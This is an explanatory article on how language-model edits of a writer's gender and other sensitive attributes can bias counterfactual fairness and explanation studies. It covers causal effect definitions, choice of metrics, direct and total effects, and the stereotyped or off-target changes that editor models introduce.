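# Bias from language-model edits of writer gender and other sensitive attributes in explanation and fairness studies

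## Counterfactual text pairs and what they measure

A counterfactual pair is two texts meant to differ only in one attribute, such as the writer's gender, and in anything that may properly change with it. Researchers use these pairs to test whether a machine-learning model's output depends on the attribute. Suppose a school uses a model to estimate the probability that a parent's message needs an urgent reply, and one message reads, "As a father of two, I still have no answer about the bus." A researcher changes "father" to "mother", runs the model again and compares the two probabilities to find out whether the model would have given a different answer if a woman had written the message.

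Gender is the sensitive attribute here, meaning a characteristic on which unequal treatment would be a concern. Race and age are other common examples. Writer gender is the gender that a text states or suggests for its author, not the gender of anyone the author describes. The tested model is the model being examined, and its sensitivity is how much its output changes when the attribute changes. Changing one word was enough for the bus message, but most texts are harder to edit, and researchers have not settled what a change of writer gender should include. They therefore now often use a second language model, the editor model, to rewrite the texts.

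In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. Each post was rewritten into four versions, one for each combination of a male or female poster and a male or female other party, and four tested models gave a verdict on every version. Only changing the poster's gender changes the gender of the writer, since the other party is a person in the story. Changing the other party's gender had a much larger effect. A female poster lowered the odds of blame by 9 to 52 percent, depending on the tested model, while a female other party multiplied them by 2.7 to 9.2.

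An editor model may make off-target changes, meaning changes it wasn't asked to make, such as correcting a spelling mistake or making the tone warmer while it changes the pronouns. If the tested model reacts to these too, part of its measured reaction to gender is actually a reaction to the off-target changes. Estimating the size of that part first requires an exact definition of what the text pair is supposed to measure.

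### The causal concept effect

Comparing the model's average output on unedited messages from mothers and fathers doesn't isolate the effect of gender. If mothers happen to write more often about sick children, their messages will get higher urgency scores even from a model that doesn't use gender. Causal inference distinguishes observing an attribute from setting it, and marks setting with the "do" operator. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a lawn sprinkler. The season influences both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, so on days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, the slipperiness of the pavement reflects the season as well as the sprinkler. Setting the sprinkler to ten minutes regardless of the season removes the season's influence on how long it runs. The expression do(D = 10) means that the running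 time D was set to ten minutes, while D = 10 means only that it was observed to be ten minutes.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, applied this idea to the question of what drives a classifier. Their example is a collection of photographs in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. Many explanation methods would then list "car" among the reasons why a classifier recognizes bicycles. If one edits the cars out and the classifier's output stays virtually the same, cars were never a reason. They defined the causal concept effect as the average change in output that comes from setting a concept C to one value instead of another:

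CaCE(c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

Here X is the input, f(X) is the tested model's output, and E is the average over all inputs the real-world process could produce. For the school, the effect of changing the writer from man to woman is the average urgency score if women had written all the messages, minus the average if men had, with everything else behind the messages unchanged.

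In one image experiment, the edit could change color and nothing else, but nobody can edit the writer's gender in a text that precisely. Each image showed a single red or green bar, and the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. Recoloring a bar while keeping its position and width did not change the classifier's predictions, so the causal concept effect of color was zero. TCAV, an explanation method that relies on correlations, still gave color a score of 1.0.

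The average says nothing about any particular message. For that there is the individual causal concept effect, which Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, defined for their collection of edited restaurant reviews:

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u) ] − f(x)

Here x is the actual text and u is the circumstances that led to it, such as the particular parent, the bus and the degree of irritation. The formula holds u fixed and changes only the concept. The first term still contains an average because the same circumstances could have led to more than one wording.

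No one can observe the message that the same parent would have sent as a woman, so an edited text, x̃, stands in for it. The difference f(x̃) − f(x) estimates the individual effect, and the mean of these differences over many pairs estimates the causal concept effect. The subtraction treats everything that differs between x and x̃ as part of the concept, so any unrelated changes made by the edit also count toward the estimate.

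### Fairness tests and explanation studies

Researchers put these differences to two uses, and they need different things from them.

A fairness test requires a judgment about whether the output should have changed, which measurement alone cannot supply. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call a classifier counterfactually fair if its scores for a text and every edited version of it differ by no more than a small amount. This requirement only makes sense when the texts deserve the same score, and the paper gives an example where they don't. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier of toxic comments should score them differently. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, make the same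 point about names, since comparing someone to Hitler is different from comparing them to Gandhi. The problem is routine in medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models rank emergency patients, changes the patient's gender and keeps the symptoms, vital signs and history the same. It excludes 22 cases from the comparison because they involve pregnancy, the prostate or another condition that would make the swap implausible.

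An explanation study does not need that judgment, because it reports an effect of gender on the output whether or not anyone objects to it. The aim is a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes what influenced the model. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) argue that such an explanation has to be causal, because a model may hold information about a text that does not affect its decision. For example, a probe might well recover the writer's gender from the internal representations of the school's model even if the urgency score never depends on it. Researchers can also use counterfactual pairs as a reference for grading other explanation methods. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) compare explanations of a single output with individual effects, and explanations of a model's general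 behavior with the average effect.

Studies often use counterfactual pairs both to explain a model and to test its fairness. Gat and colleagues give the example of a hiring model, where finding that gender outweighs experience would help explain the model's decisions and also raise a fairness concern. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) state in *Compared to What?* that their method measures sensitivity, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. A faulty edit can make a fairness test wrongly find a model biased or unbiased. In an explanation study, it distorts the reference against which explanations are judged, so an accurate explanation may look wrong.

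### Signed change, absolute change and flips

How the researcher combines the differences from each pair matters a good deal. Suppose four messages to the school each have a father's and a mother's version, and the school treats a message as urgent when its score is at least 0.5.

| Message | Father's version | Mother's version | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.46 | −0.07 | urgent, then not urgent |
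| 2 | 0.47 | 0.52 | +0.05 | not urgent, then urgent |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | −0.02 | urgent both times |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 | not urgent both times |

The mean signed change is (−0.07 + 0.05 − 0.02 + 0.04) / 4 = 0. The mean absolute change, which ignores the signs, is 0.18 / 4 = 0.045. The flip rate, the share of pairs whose categorical answer changes, is 2 out of 4, or 50 percent.

All of these are correct. The mean signed change estimates the causal concept effect, which is whether being a woman raises or lowers scores overall. In this tiny sample it does neither. The mean absolute change measures how far the score of a typical message moves in either direction. Garg and colleagues use it for their fairness measure, which is sensible because one parent's gain of five points doesn't make up for another's loss of seven. The flip rate measures how often the decision would have been different,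 which is what matters to a parent waiting for a reply.

Abraham and colleagues use a similar name, "absolute causal concept effect", for a different measure. They average the signed changes and then take the absolute value. For the four messages, this gives 0, whereas the mean absolute change is 0.045.

The flip rate depends on the threshold as well as on the model. With the same scores, no decision flips at a threshold of 0.6, and only the decision on message 3 flips at 0.8. The flip rate also misses changes that don't cross the threshold, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, which Yang and colleagues point out is a real change. They found this problem in professional biographies. They changed the gender of the person described (not of the writer) and asked a model, Qwen3-32B, whether the person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor"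 by about half a unit, a clear shift in one direction. But the scores were typically so far from the threshold that the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the rate for harmless rewordings.

The Reddit study has the opposite pattern. When GPT-4o changed the poster's gender, Qwen-32B's verdict flipped in 3,977 of about 22,500 comparisons, or roughly 18 percent, but the odds of blame were only 9 percent lower for women. Across the four tested models, between 52 and 64 percent of the flips on the poster's gender favored women, so many of them cancelled out. Chance probably accounts for some of the flips too, because when Sharma and colleagues ran Qwen-32B five times on identical texts, 6 to 8 percent of the verdicts differed from the majority. Such random variation tends to cancel out in a signed average but not in an absolute change or a flip rate, which count changes in either direction.

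Counting flips by direction recovers some of the information that the plain flip rate loses. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), a study of gender cues in fake-news detection, defines a directional flip rate as the share of all items that change from one given label to another. For the school messages, this rate is 25 percent from urgent to not urgent and 25 percent the other way. Sharma and colleagues subtract the rate in one direction from the rate in the other. In their results pooled across edits to the poster and to the other party, Qwen-32B looks nearly twice as biased as GPT-5 mini by flip rate (19.1 percent versus 10.7 percent), but about equally biased by net shift in favor of women (5.2 points versus 4.8 points).

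### From word lists to language models

Early edits substituted words from a list. Garg and colleagues swapped 50 identity terms for one another in online comments, and also filled templates such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE". The method was easy to apply and exposed serious faults. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent probability of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" 2 percent. But templates look little like real writing, and swapping single words in real comments soon fails. Turning "Christians go to church" into a sentence about Jews also requires changing "church" to "synagogue", and swapping a word with two meanings may produce nonsense. People can make such edits, and Abraham and colleagues paid crowdworkers 25 cents for each restaurant review they rewrote. The resulting text was natural, but every additional pair cost money.

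Language models removed most of that expense while keeping the freedom to change several words at once. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) gave cost and speed as their reasons for using language models instead of human editors. A year later, Gat and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite tweets to suggest a writer of another age, gender or job. Researchers still use word lists too. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) uses them to change gendered words in student essays before comparing the feedback that models give. Language models made it practical to edit texts on a larger scale, and the Reddit study has more than 45,000 texts, counting all four versions of every post. But the changes are harder to identify. A researcher who substitutes one word knows exactly what changed, while one who has GPT-4o rewrite a post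 of about 350 words has to compare the versions to find out.

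## What it can mean to change a writer's gender

Comparing two versions of a text shows what the editor model changed, but to judge which changes were mistakes, a researcher must first decide what a change of writer gender should include. Suppose a father writes to the school, "Our son waited forty minutes for the bus again. Please call me today." Nothing in the message shows that a man wrote it. A researcher could make a man's version and a woman's version in at least three ways.

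| How the text shows gender | Man's version | Woman's version |
|---|---|---|
| Name or statement | Signed "Daniel, Leo's father" | Signed "Laura, Leo's mother" |
| Gendered words | Adds "My wife and I both work until six." | Adds "My husband and I both work until six." |
| Writing style | "Please call me today." | "So sorry to bother you again! Could someone call me today?" |

Each row is a different experiment. The signatures test whether the urgency score depends on a stated gender, although a name may also suggest an age, a social class or an ethnic background. The sentences about a spouse test whether the model infers the writer's gender from a relationship. They are ambiguous because a man can have a husband, so the model may be reacting to sexual orientation. The change in style doesn't state a gender and relies on a guess that women apologize more. The model might give an apologetic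 message a lower score whoever wrote it.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, measured how much this choice matters. They took questions about symptoms, salaries and legal problems whose correct answers didn't depend on who was asking, and added to each a first name, an explicit description such as "Black male", or an earlier conversation with a user from the group in question. They then compared the answers of LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two gender cues gave clearly opposite results, one favoring men and the other women. Of the results from single cues, 22.6 percent disagreed with the majority direction in their combination. The majority isn't necessarily right, but a study that used only one cue could easily have reported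 the opposite bias.

### Gendered words and stated gender in essay feedback

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* compared two ways of indicating gender, using the same essays for both. The researchers chose 600 student essays that contained gendered words and asked six models for feedback. In one experiment, they used a list of 192 word pairs to change male words to female ones in 300 essays and female words to male ones in the other 300. This changes the gender of the people in the essay but not of the student who wrote it. For example, a woman who was late for work became a man.

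The other experiment did change writer gender, but only in the instructions. The researchers kept the essays the same and described the student as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school, or Alex at a mixed school, with matching pronouns.

To compare the feedback, they converted each response into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They measured the distance between two responses as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their embeddings. They shuffled the group labels 5,000 times to see how large the average distance would be if gender made no difference. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, for which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

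| Tested model | Male words to female | Female words to male | John or Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | not significant | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | not significant | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | not significant | not significant |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | not significant | not significant |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | not significant | 1.19 |

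The six models look almost identical when tested with word swaps, but stating the student's gender has no detectable effect on three of them and a very large effect on Llama-3-8B.

Some of the distance in the word-swap results may come from repeated words rather than different treatment, because feedback often repeats words from the essay. For example, one swap turned "Seagoing Cowboys", the subject of an assignment, into "Seagoing Cowgirls", and GPT-4o mini then praised the student's passion for the Seagoing Cowgirls. Repetition alone wouldn't explain why the swaps from female to male had no effect, but those swaps used different essays.

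The researchers also requested feedback on 300 unchanged essays a second time, as a baseline for random variation. The average distance between the two rounds differed from the shuffled average by at most 0.0003, compared with 0.0075 to 0.0107 for the swaps from male to female. Random variation therefore seems too small to explain the swap results. But the baseline is puzzling, because two comments on the same essay should be much more alike than comments on different essays. For GPT-5 mini, the two rounds of feedback were 0.1610 apart on average, and shuffled responses were 0.1612 apart. The test apparently doesn't capture how feedback on each essay changed, which makes the effect sizes hard to interpret.

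The researchers also compared the wording of a sample of 50 responses per group. GPT-4o mini used slightly more language that supported the student's independence, such as "you could", for John than for Emily (28 versus 27.1 on their scale). It used the least for Alex (25.5), so the result doesn't fit a simple pattern in which the model treats a student whose gender is unmarked like a boy.

### Why one attribute can have several effects

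John and Emily differ in name, pronoun and type of school, and Llama-3-8B may have reacted to any of these. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they speak of "the effect" of a treatment, because they have to assume that the treatment works the same way however a person came to receive it. This assumption is called treatment variation irrelevance. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. One mother may stop after a few weeks, another may continue for months, and some add formula. A baby's weight at three months could differ between these versions, so "starting breastfeeding" doesn't have a single effect on it. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* makes the general point that a person may then have more than one potential outcome under what looks like a single treatment.

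Yang and colleagues apply this to text. They call every edit to a writer's gender a compound treatment, a term from the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele, because a researcher can change gender only by changing words, which changes other things too. Swapping a single word doesn't avoid the problem, because the researcher still doesn't know all the ways the swap affected how the model processed the text.

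VanderWeele and Hernán described three ways to deal with multiple versions of a treatment, and each has a counterpart in text editing:

- **Define the treatment more narrowly.** "The effect of signing as Laura instead of Daniel" is a clear question, but the answer may not apply to other names, let alone to other ways of showing gender.
- **Try several versions and check that the effect is stable.** Tonneau and colleagues did this for names, descriptions and past conversations, and the effect wasn't stable.
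- **Estimate an average over the versions.** This requires a decision about how much weight each version gets. If few parents mention a spouse when they write to the school, messages that do so shouldn't dominate the average.

Yang and colleagues use a form of the last approach, comparing the targeted edits with harmless paraphrases. They test the average effect of the particular wordings used and don't present it as the effect of gender itself.

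### Direct and total effects

After choosing how the text shows gender, researchers still have to decide what else should change with it. For example, if a father's message mentions his job and the editor model rewrites it as a mother's, they have to decide whether the job should stay the same.

Whether an edit to the writer's gender should also change the writer's job depends on whether the job is a confounder or a mediator. A confounder is linked to both the attribute and the outcome but is not a result of the attribute. Suppose most fathers who write to the school happen to live on one bus route, and that route has more breakdowns. The route should stay the same in the mother's version, because the family would have lived in the same place if the mother had written instead. A mediator is affected by the attribute and in turn affects the outcome. If women in the district more often work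 part-time because they are expected to look after the children, working hours are a mediator.

The total effect of gender is its causal concept effect, which includes everything that gender changes along the way, such as working hours. The direct effect leaves those mediators out. One form of it, the controlled direct effect, sets the job J to the same value j for both values of the writer's gender G:

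E[ f(X) | do(G = woman, J = j) ] − E[ f(X) | do(G = man, J = j) ]

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, explain the difference with a case from the 1970s. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 percent of men who applied to its graduate programs and 35 percent of women. The gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into, and it vanished within departments. The controlled direct effect of sex is the difference in admissions between everyone reporting being male and everyone reporting being female, if they all applied to the mathematics department. The natural direct effect is the difference when people apply wherever they like and only the sex on the form changes. An edit that changes each father's gender but keeps his own job is closest to the natural direct effect.

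Gat and colleagues showed how to prompt an editor model for either the direct or the total effect. In their example, a patient writes to a doctor about a cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste, and a classifier estimates which disease the patient has. One disease can cause both the cough and the loss of taste, so they treat loss of taste as a confounder. A strong cough can itself cause a sore throat, so the sore throat is a mediator. In both prompts, they told GPT-4 to make the cough weaker. For the direct effect, they added, "Keep the symptom of lack of taste and sore throat fixed." For the total effect, they told it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and added, "Notice that a cough could impact the sore throat."

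GPT-4 followed the direct-effect prompt in both examples, weakening the cough and leaving the throat painful. With the total-effect prompt, it left the sore throat about the same in one version and reduced it to "a slight soreness" in the other. Either version could be right, since a milder cough doesn't always mean a milder sore throat. Gat and colleagues therefore recommend generating several versions, but warn that the model may not produce each outcome as often as it would occur in reality.

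For the school's message, a direct-effect prompt would specify a mother's version with the same job, topic and tone. A total-effect prompt would add that the writer's gender could affect her working hours. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.40 to the father's message, which mentions a full-time job. It gives a mother's version 0.42 with the same job and 0.34 with a part-time one. The direct effect is +0.02, which favors the mother. If half of such writers would have worked part-time as women, the total effect is (0.42 + 0.34) / 2 − 0.40 = −0.02, which favors the father.

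Which result a researcher needs depends on the question. Testing whether the model treats otherwise similar parents alike requires the direct effect, while measuring how all the consequences of gender affect the score requires the total effect. But the total effect depends on the figure of one half, and if nobody supplies that figure, the editor model has to estimate it. If GPT-4 gives mothers part-time jobs more often than mothers actually have them, that stereotype becomes part of the measured effect.

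### What this writer would have written

Someone who asks for a woman's version of a parent's message to a school may be asking what that parent would have written as a woman, or what women who write to the school typically write. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues define a counterfactual edit as an answer to the first kind of question and give three steps for producing one. The editor infers which background facts probably led to the events in the text, changes one event by an imagined intervention, and works out the consequences while leaving everything else unchanged.

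Their example starts with a text in which Oswald shoots Kennedy, apparently acting alone, and Kennedy dies. If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, Kennedy would have lived. But if one learns that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, and still knows that Kennedy was killed, the natural conclusion is that someone else shot him. Writing A = 1 for Oswald shooting, B = 0 for Kennedy dying and C = 0 for nobody else shooting, the counterfactual edit draws a text T from

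P( T_{A=0} | A = 1, B = 0, C = 0 )

The subscript means that an intervention sets A to 0, while the facts after the bar are what really happened. The other kind of text comes from P( T | A = 0, B = 0 ), which describes situations where Oswald didn't shoot and Kennedy died anyway. The background facts in those situations can be completely different.

Raghavan and colleagues tested models on 2,377 short scenarios, and frontier models scored 53.94 percent on average. In one scenario, a professor notices that the night sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked what would have happened if he had played music, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the sky would have been clear. In another scenario, a surgeon schedules an operation for a broken leg. When asked to rewrite the story so that the surgeon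 recommended physiotherapy instead, Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture from the story.

None of these examples concerns gender. The prompts deliberately used everyday language and did not list what to keep fixed, whereas the prompts of Gat and colleagues did. More careful instructions may prevent some of the errors, but a similar mistake in the school's message would be easy to miss. If asked for a mother's version, an editor model might add a sick child because mothers' messages often mention one, even though nothing about this family suggests the child would have been ill.

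Even an accurate description of how women typically write would be of limited use for the change in style, the third row of the table. *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012) studied about 14,000 Twitter users and found that some words were more common among women and others among men. But grouping the users by the words they used revealed many different styles. Some groups were mostly women or mostly men, yet used certain words in ways that went against the overall pattern for their gender. Some individuals also wrote in a style more typical of the other gender. An average difference between women and men therefore doesn't determine how a particular father would have written as a woman. An editor model that adds apologies and exclamation marks produces one of many possible styles, and leaving the father's style unchanged may be just as realistic.

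### Can gender change while everything else stays the same?

Some scholars object to the whole idea of changing only a person's race or gender. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) makes this argument about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Her objection is theoretical. She thinks researchers can work around the practical problem many people had raised, that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment, for example by changing the name on a job application. But researchers who do this assume that two candidates can be identical apart from race. In her view, race is a social status created by centuries of slavery, segregation and other practices, rather than a physical trait like skin color. This status affects how people interpret everything else about a person, so an employer will interpret the same qualifications differently depending on the candidate's race.

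Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the argument to sex and to the causal diagrams behind direct and total effects. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one can change a single causal link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to changing Catholicism one piece at a time. An individual Catholic may reject the infallibility of the Pope, but if the whole religion dropped the doctrine, being Catholic would mean something different. Similarly, they argue that the fact that more men than women study mathematics is part of what sex means in our society, not merely an effect of sex. If sex were only a physical trait, like having attached earlobes, rejecting someone for it might be irrational or unkind, but it wouldn't be wrong in the distinctive way that sex discrimination is.

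For edited messages, this casts doubt on the direct effect in particular. An editor model can keep the words "I'm an engineer" when it turns a father into a mother. But if readers find a woman engineer more unusual, they will infer something different about the writer from the same words, so the edit hasn't held fixed everything the words convey.

A common response is to study perceived race instead. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in causal inference. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends the experiments differently, arguing that an experimenter who changes the name on an application changes a signal of the applicant's race, not the race itself. If C is the category, S the signal and Y the outcome, the experimenter sets S to the value it would normally have if C were different, and observes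 Y. The name matters only because employers take it as evidence of race. Weinberger compares this to selling a painting, whose price depends on its authenticity. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a seller can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

Weinberger agrees with part of the objection. Such a test can't show what race is, or why discrimination based on it is especially wrong. It also can't always determine which comparison to make. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If we compare him with a woman married to a man, who would have kept her job, he was fired because of his sex. If we compare him with a woman married to a woman, who would also have been fired, the reason was his sexual orientation. Changing "my wife" to "my husband" in the school's message raises the same problem, and a better edit wouldn't solve it.

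This defense seems enough to support a limited conclusion, for example that the urgency score falls when "Laura" replaces "Daniel". To call that a reaction to gender, the researcher also needs evidence that the tested model treats the name as a sign of gender. Weinberger notes that in a famous study of job applications, the experimenters first surveyed people and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were more common among Black Americans but which respondents didn't reliably identify as Black.

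Tonneau and colleagues ran a similar check on models, asking them to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3 percent of the time when given an explicit description, and between 8.6 and 35.6 percent of the time when given names, depending on the list of names. They also rewrote questions in African American Vernacular English. OLMo2-7B never guessed from the dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers shifted more with dialect than those of the other two models. A model's guess isn't a reliable record of what influenced its answer, but this result gives little reason to attribute the shift to race. The model may be reacting to unfamiliar grammar. A text edited only in style to read as a woman's needs the same check, because the score can change even if the model never infers that the writer is a woman.

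## What language models alter when they rewrite a text for another writer

When a researcher asks a language model to make a message sound as if a woman wrote it, the edit depends on the model's assumptions about how a woman would write. Gat and colleagues gave GPT-4 such instructions for thousands of tweets. They published their prompts, an example and the frequency of every label, so readers can trace what else changed with the writer.

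### How GPT-4 rewrote the tweets

The tweets came from a 2016 competition in stance detection, the task of determining whether a writer supports, opposes or is neutral about a subject. The subjects were abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton, and human annotators had already labeled the stance of every tweet. Gat and colleagues wanted to measure how a stance classifier reacts to the writer's age, gender and job, so they invented profiles for the writers and had GPT-4 edit the tweets to match:

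1. They left 30 percent of the 4,000 tweets unedited and recorded all three attributes as unknown.
2. For each of the other tweets, they chose two of the three attributes at random and assigned values to them. The writer could be a teenager or elderly, female or male, and a farmer or a professor.
3. GPT-4 edited the tweet to sound as if this person had written it. In the same response, it labeled the stance of the new tweet.
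4. For each of the 500 tweets in the test set, GPT-4 wrote six more versions. Each version changed one attribute to one of its two other values, with "unknown" counting as a value.

The published frequencies don't fit this description exactly. Age and job are both unknown in only 8.4 percent of the tweets, so at most 8.4 percent can have a completely unknown profile, not 30 percent. Gat and colleagues labeled all the unedited tweets "unknown", so an original tweet that mentions "my husband" would still count as having a writer of unknown gender.

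They also assigned more of the tweets in favor of a subject to profiles of women, teenagers and professors, and more of the tweets against to profiles of men, elderly people and farmers. The middle column below gives the share of each group's tweets that the human annotators labeled as in favor before editing. The last column gives the share that GPT-4 labeled as in favor afterwards.

| Assigned writer | In favor, original label | In favor, GPT-4's label |
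|---|---|---|
| Female | 45% | 28% |
| Male | 17% | 10% |
| Teenager | 48% | 27% |
| Elderly | 12% | 9% |
| Professor | 52% | 23% |
| Farmer | 8% | 8% |

Gat and colleagues introduced these correlations deliberately. If the writer's gender did not help predict a tweet's stance, a classifier trained on the tweets would probably not use it, and an explanation method would have no effect to find.

The prompt in step 3 specified the new writer but not what to preserve, whereas the prompts about the patient's cough had listed the symptoms to keep fixed. The prompt in step 4 included the writer's current profile, but no instruction to keep the rest of that profile the same. Most pairs in the test set compare two GPT-4 texts. When the starting tweet is unedited, however, the pair compares a person's text with GPT-4's, so the difference also includes whatever distinguishes that person's writing from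 GPT-4's.

### A tweet from a teenage girl

In their published example, Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make a tweet in favor of feminism sound as if "a teenage female wrote it". The original writer's age, gender and job were all unknown. Several phrases in the result could signal a teenage female writer.

| Phrase in the edited tweet | What it might signal |
|---|---|
| "OMG, like, I totally" | Youth, femininity or both |
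| "cuz" | Youth, or only informality |
| "my stepmom" | A writer young enough to report to a parent |
| "some guy shouted stuff at me" | A woman, from the event, and a young person, from the vague wording |
| "#JustSaying" | A casual tone (the original hashtag was "#SemST") |

This rewrite changed the writer's age and gender in a single step, and no reader can divide its phrases between the two. "OMG, like, I totally", for example, is a stereotype of how teenage girls in particular talk. If a classifier scored this tweet differently from the original, the cause could be the writer's age, her gender, the slang or the new hashtag.

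The test versions avoid part of this problem because they change one attribute at a time. Gat and colleagues show one in which the girl becomes a farmer. The shouting now happens "out in the fields", which is a reasonable way to indicate her job. But the opening "OMG" has become "Gosh", which removes one of the signs that she is a teenager, although her age was supposed to stay the same. The stepmother has become "ma", which may be a rural word for the same woman or may refer to a different parent.

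Gat and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that using GPT-4 to change attributes such as the writer's gender could introduce additional biases, but they don't estimate how large these biases might be.

### Why so many tweets became neutral

The human annotators had labeled 25.5 percent of the original tweets neutral, while GPT-4 labeled 64.8 percent of the final tweets neutral. Of the tweets originally against a subject, 58 percent became neutral, as did 48 percent of those in favor. Only 5 percent of the originally neutral tweets acquired a stance.

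The edits may have weakened the opinions, since phrases about farming leave less room in a tweet for an argument about climate change. But GPT-4 may also apply the label "neutral" more readily than the annotators did, for instance when a writer only hints at an opinion. GPT-4 produced the edit and the label in the same response, so the frequencies can't separate these explanations. One could separate them by having GPT-4 label the original tweets and people label the edited ones. If GPT-4 also labeled about 65 percent of the originals neutral, the edits would explain little of the difference between its labels and the annotators'.

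Either way, the planted correlation became weaker. Before editing, the share of tweets in favor was 29 points higher for the invented women than for the invented men, and with GPT-4's labels the gap was 17 points. Accordingly, Gat and colleagues found that a classifier's predictions depended less on the writer's profile when it was trained on the new labels than when it was trained on the original ones.

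### Four kinds of error

The tweets contain several problems that distort a measurement in different ways. Suppose a father writes to the school, "Bus was 40 mins late AGAIN. im at work til 6 so call my cell. Leos dad". An editor model that rewrites this as a mother's message could make any of the following errors.

| Error | Possible result in the mother's message |
|---|---|
| Stereotyped addition | "I was worried sick about him." |
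| Erasure of the writer's own cues | The clipped, impatient style disappears |
| Incidental change | "40 mins" becomes "forty minutes", and "im" becomes "I'm" |
| Failed or inconsistent edit | The signature reads "Laura, Leo's dad" |

One change can be two errors at once. A missing apostrophe may be a meaningless slip, or it may reflect the writer's age or schooling, in which case correcting it also erases a cue. Either way, the correction can change the school's urgency score, because that depends on whether the tested model responds to the apostrophe.

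### Stereotyped additions

Some studies of stereotypes prompt a model to write from scratch as a member of a group. An editor model instead starts with an existing text, whose content limits what the model can plausibly add. Studies of generated personas therefore show which stereotypes a model can produce, but not how often those stereotypes appear in texts it edits.

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) measured caricature in personas simulated by GPT-4. They had the model write online forum comments as 15 kinds of people, including a woman, a man, a nonbinary person and an unspecified "person", and collected 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic. They counted a persona as a caricature only if a classifier could tell its comments from those of the unspecified person and the comments exaggerated what was typical of the persona at the expense of the topic.

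To measure exaggeration, they found the words that distinguish a persona's comments on no particular topic from an unspecified person's comments on the topic. These words define the two ends of an axis. Writing s for the average similarity of a set of comments to the persona's end of the axis, the score for a woman is:

exaggeration = [ s(woman, topic) − s(person, topic) ] / [ s(woman, no topic) − s(person, topic) ]

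For example, a score of 0 means that the woman's comments on health are no closer to the persona's end than anyone's comments on health. A score of 1 means they are as close to it as the comments GPT-4 writes for a woman when given no topic.

Nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores on the forum. Personas of women and men had low scores, and their comments were also the hardest to tell from those of the unspecified person. Broad topics such as health or education produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. This is mildly encouraging for editing, since a message about a particular bus is very specific. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't test edits.

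A text with a low score can still contain stereotypes. When GPT-4 was asked to write as a woman and given no topic, one of its comments praised a new vacuum cleaner that had made "my cleaning routine so much easier and efficient". Cheng and colleagues found various other gender stereotypes in the comments written as women. The score measures whether the persona displaces the topic, so a comment can stay on its topic, mention housework in passing and still score low. An editor model that changes a father into a mother would likely add a single remark of this kind.

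These stereotypes likely arise in part because people seldom state their gender or race when they write online, and texts that do mention an identity are often written by people who don't share it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that models asked to speak as a group therefore tend to reproduce what outsiders think of it. To test this, the researchers compared answers from four models with those of 3,200 participants, covering 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to.

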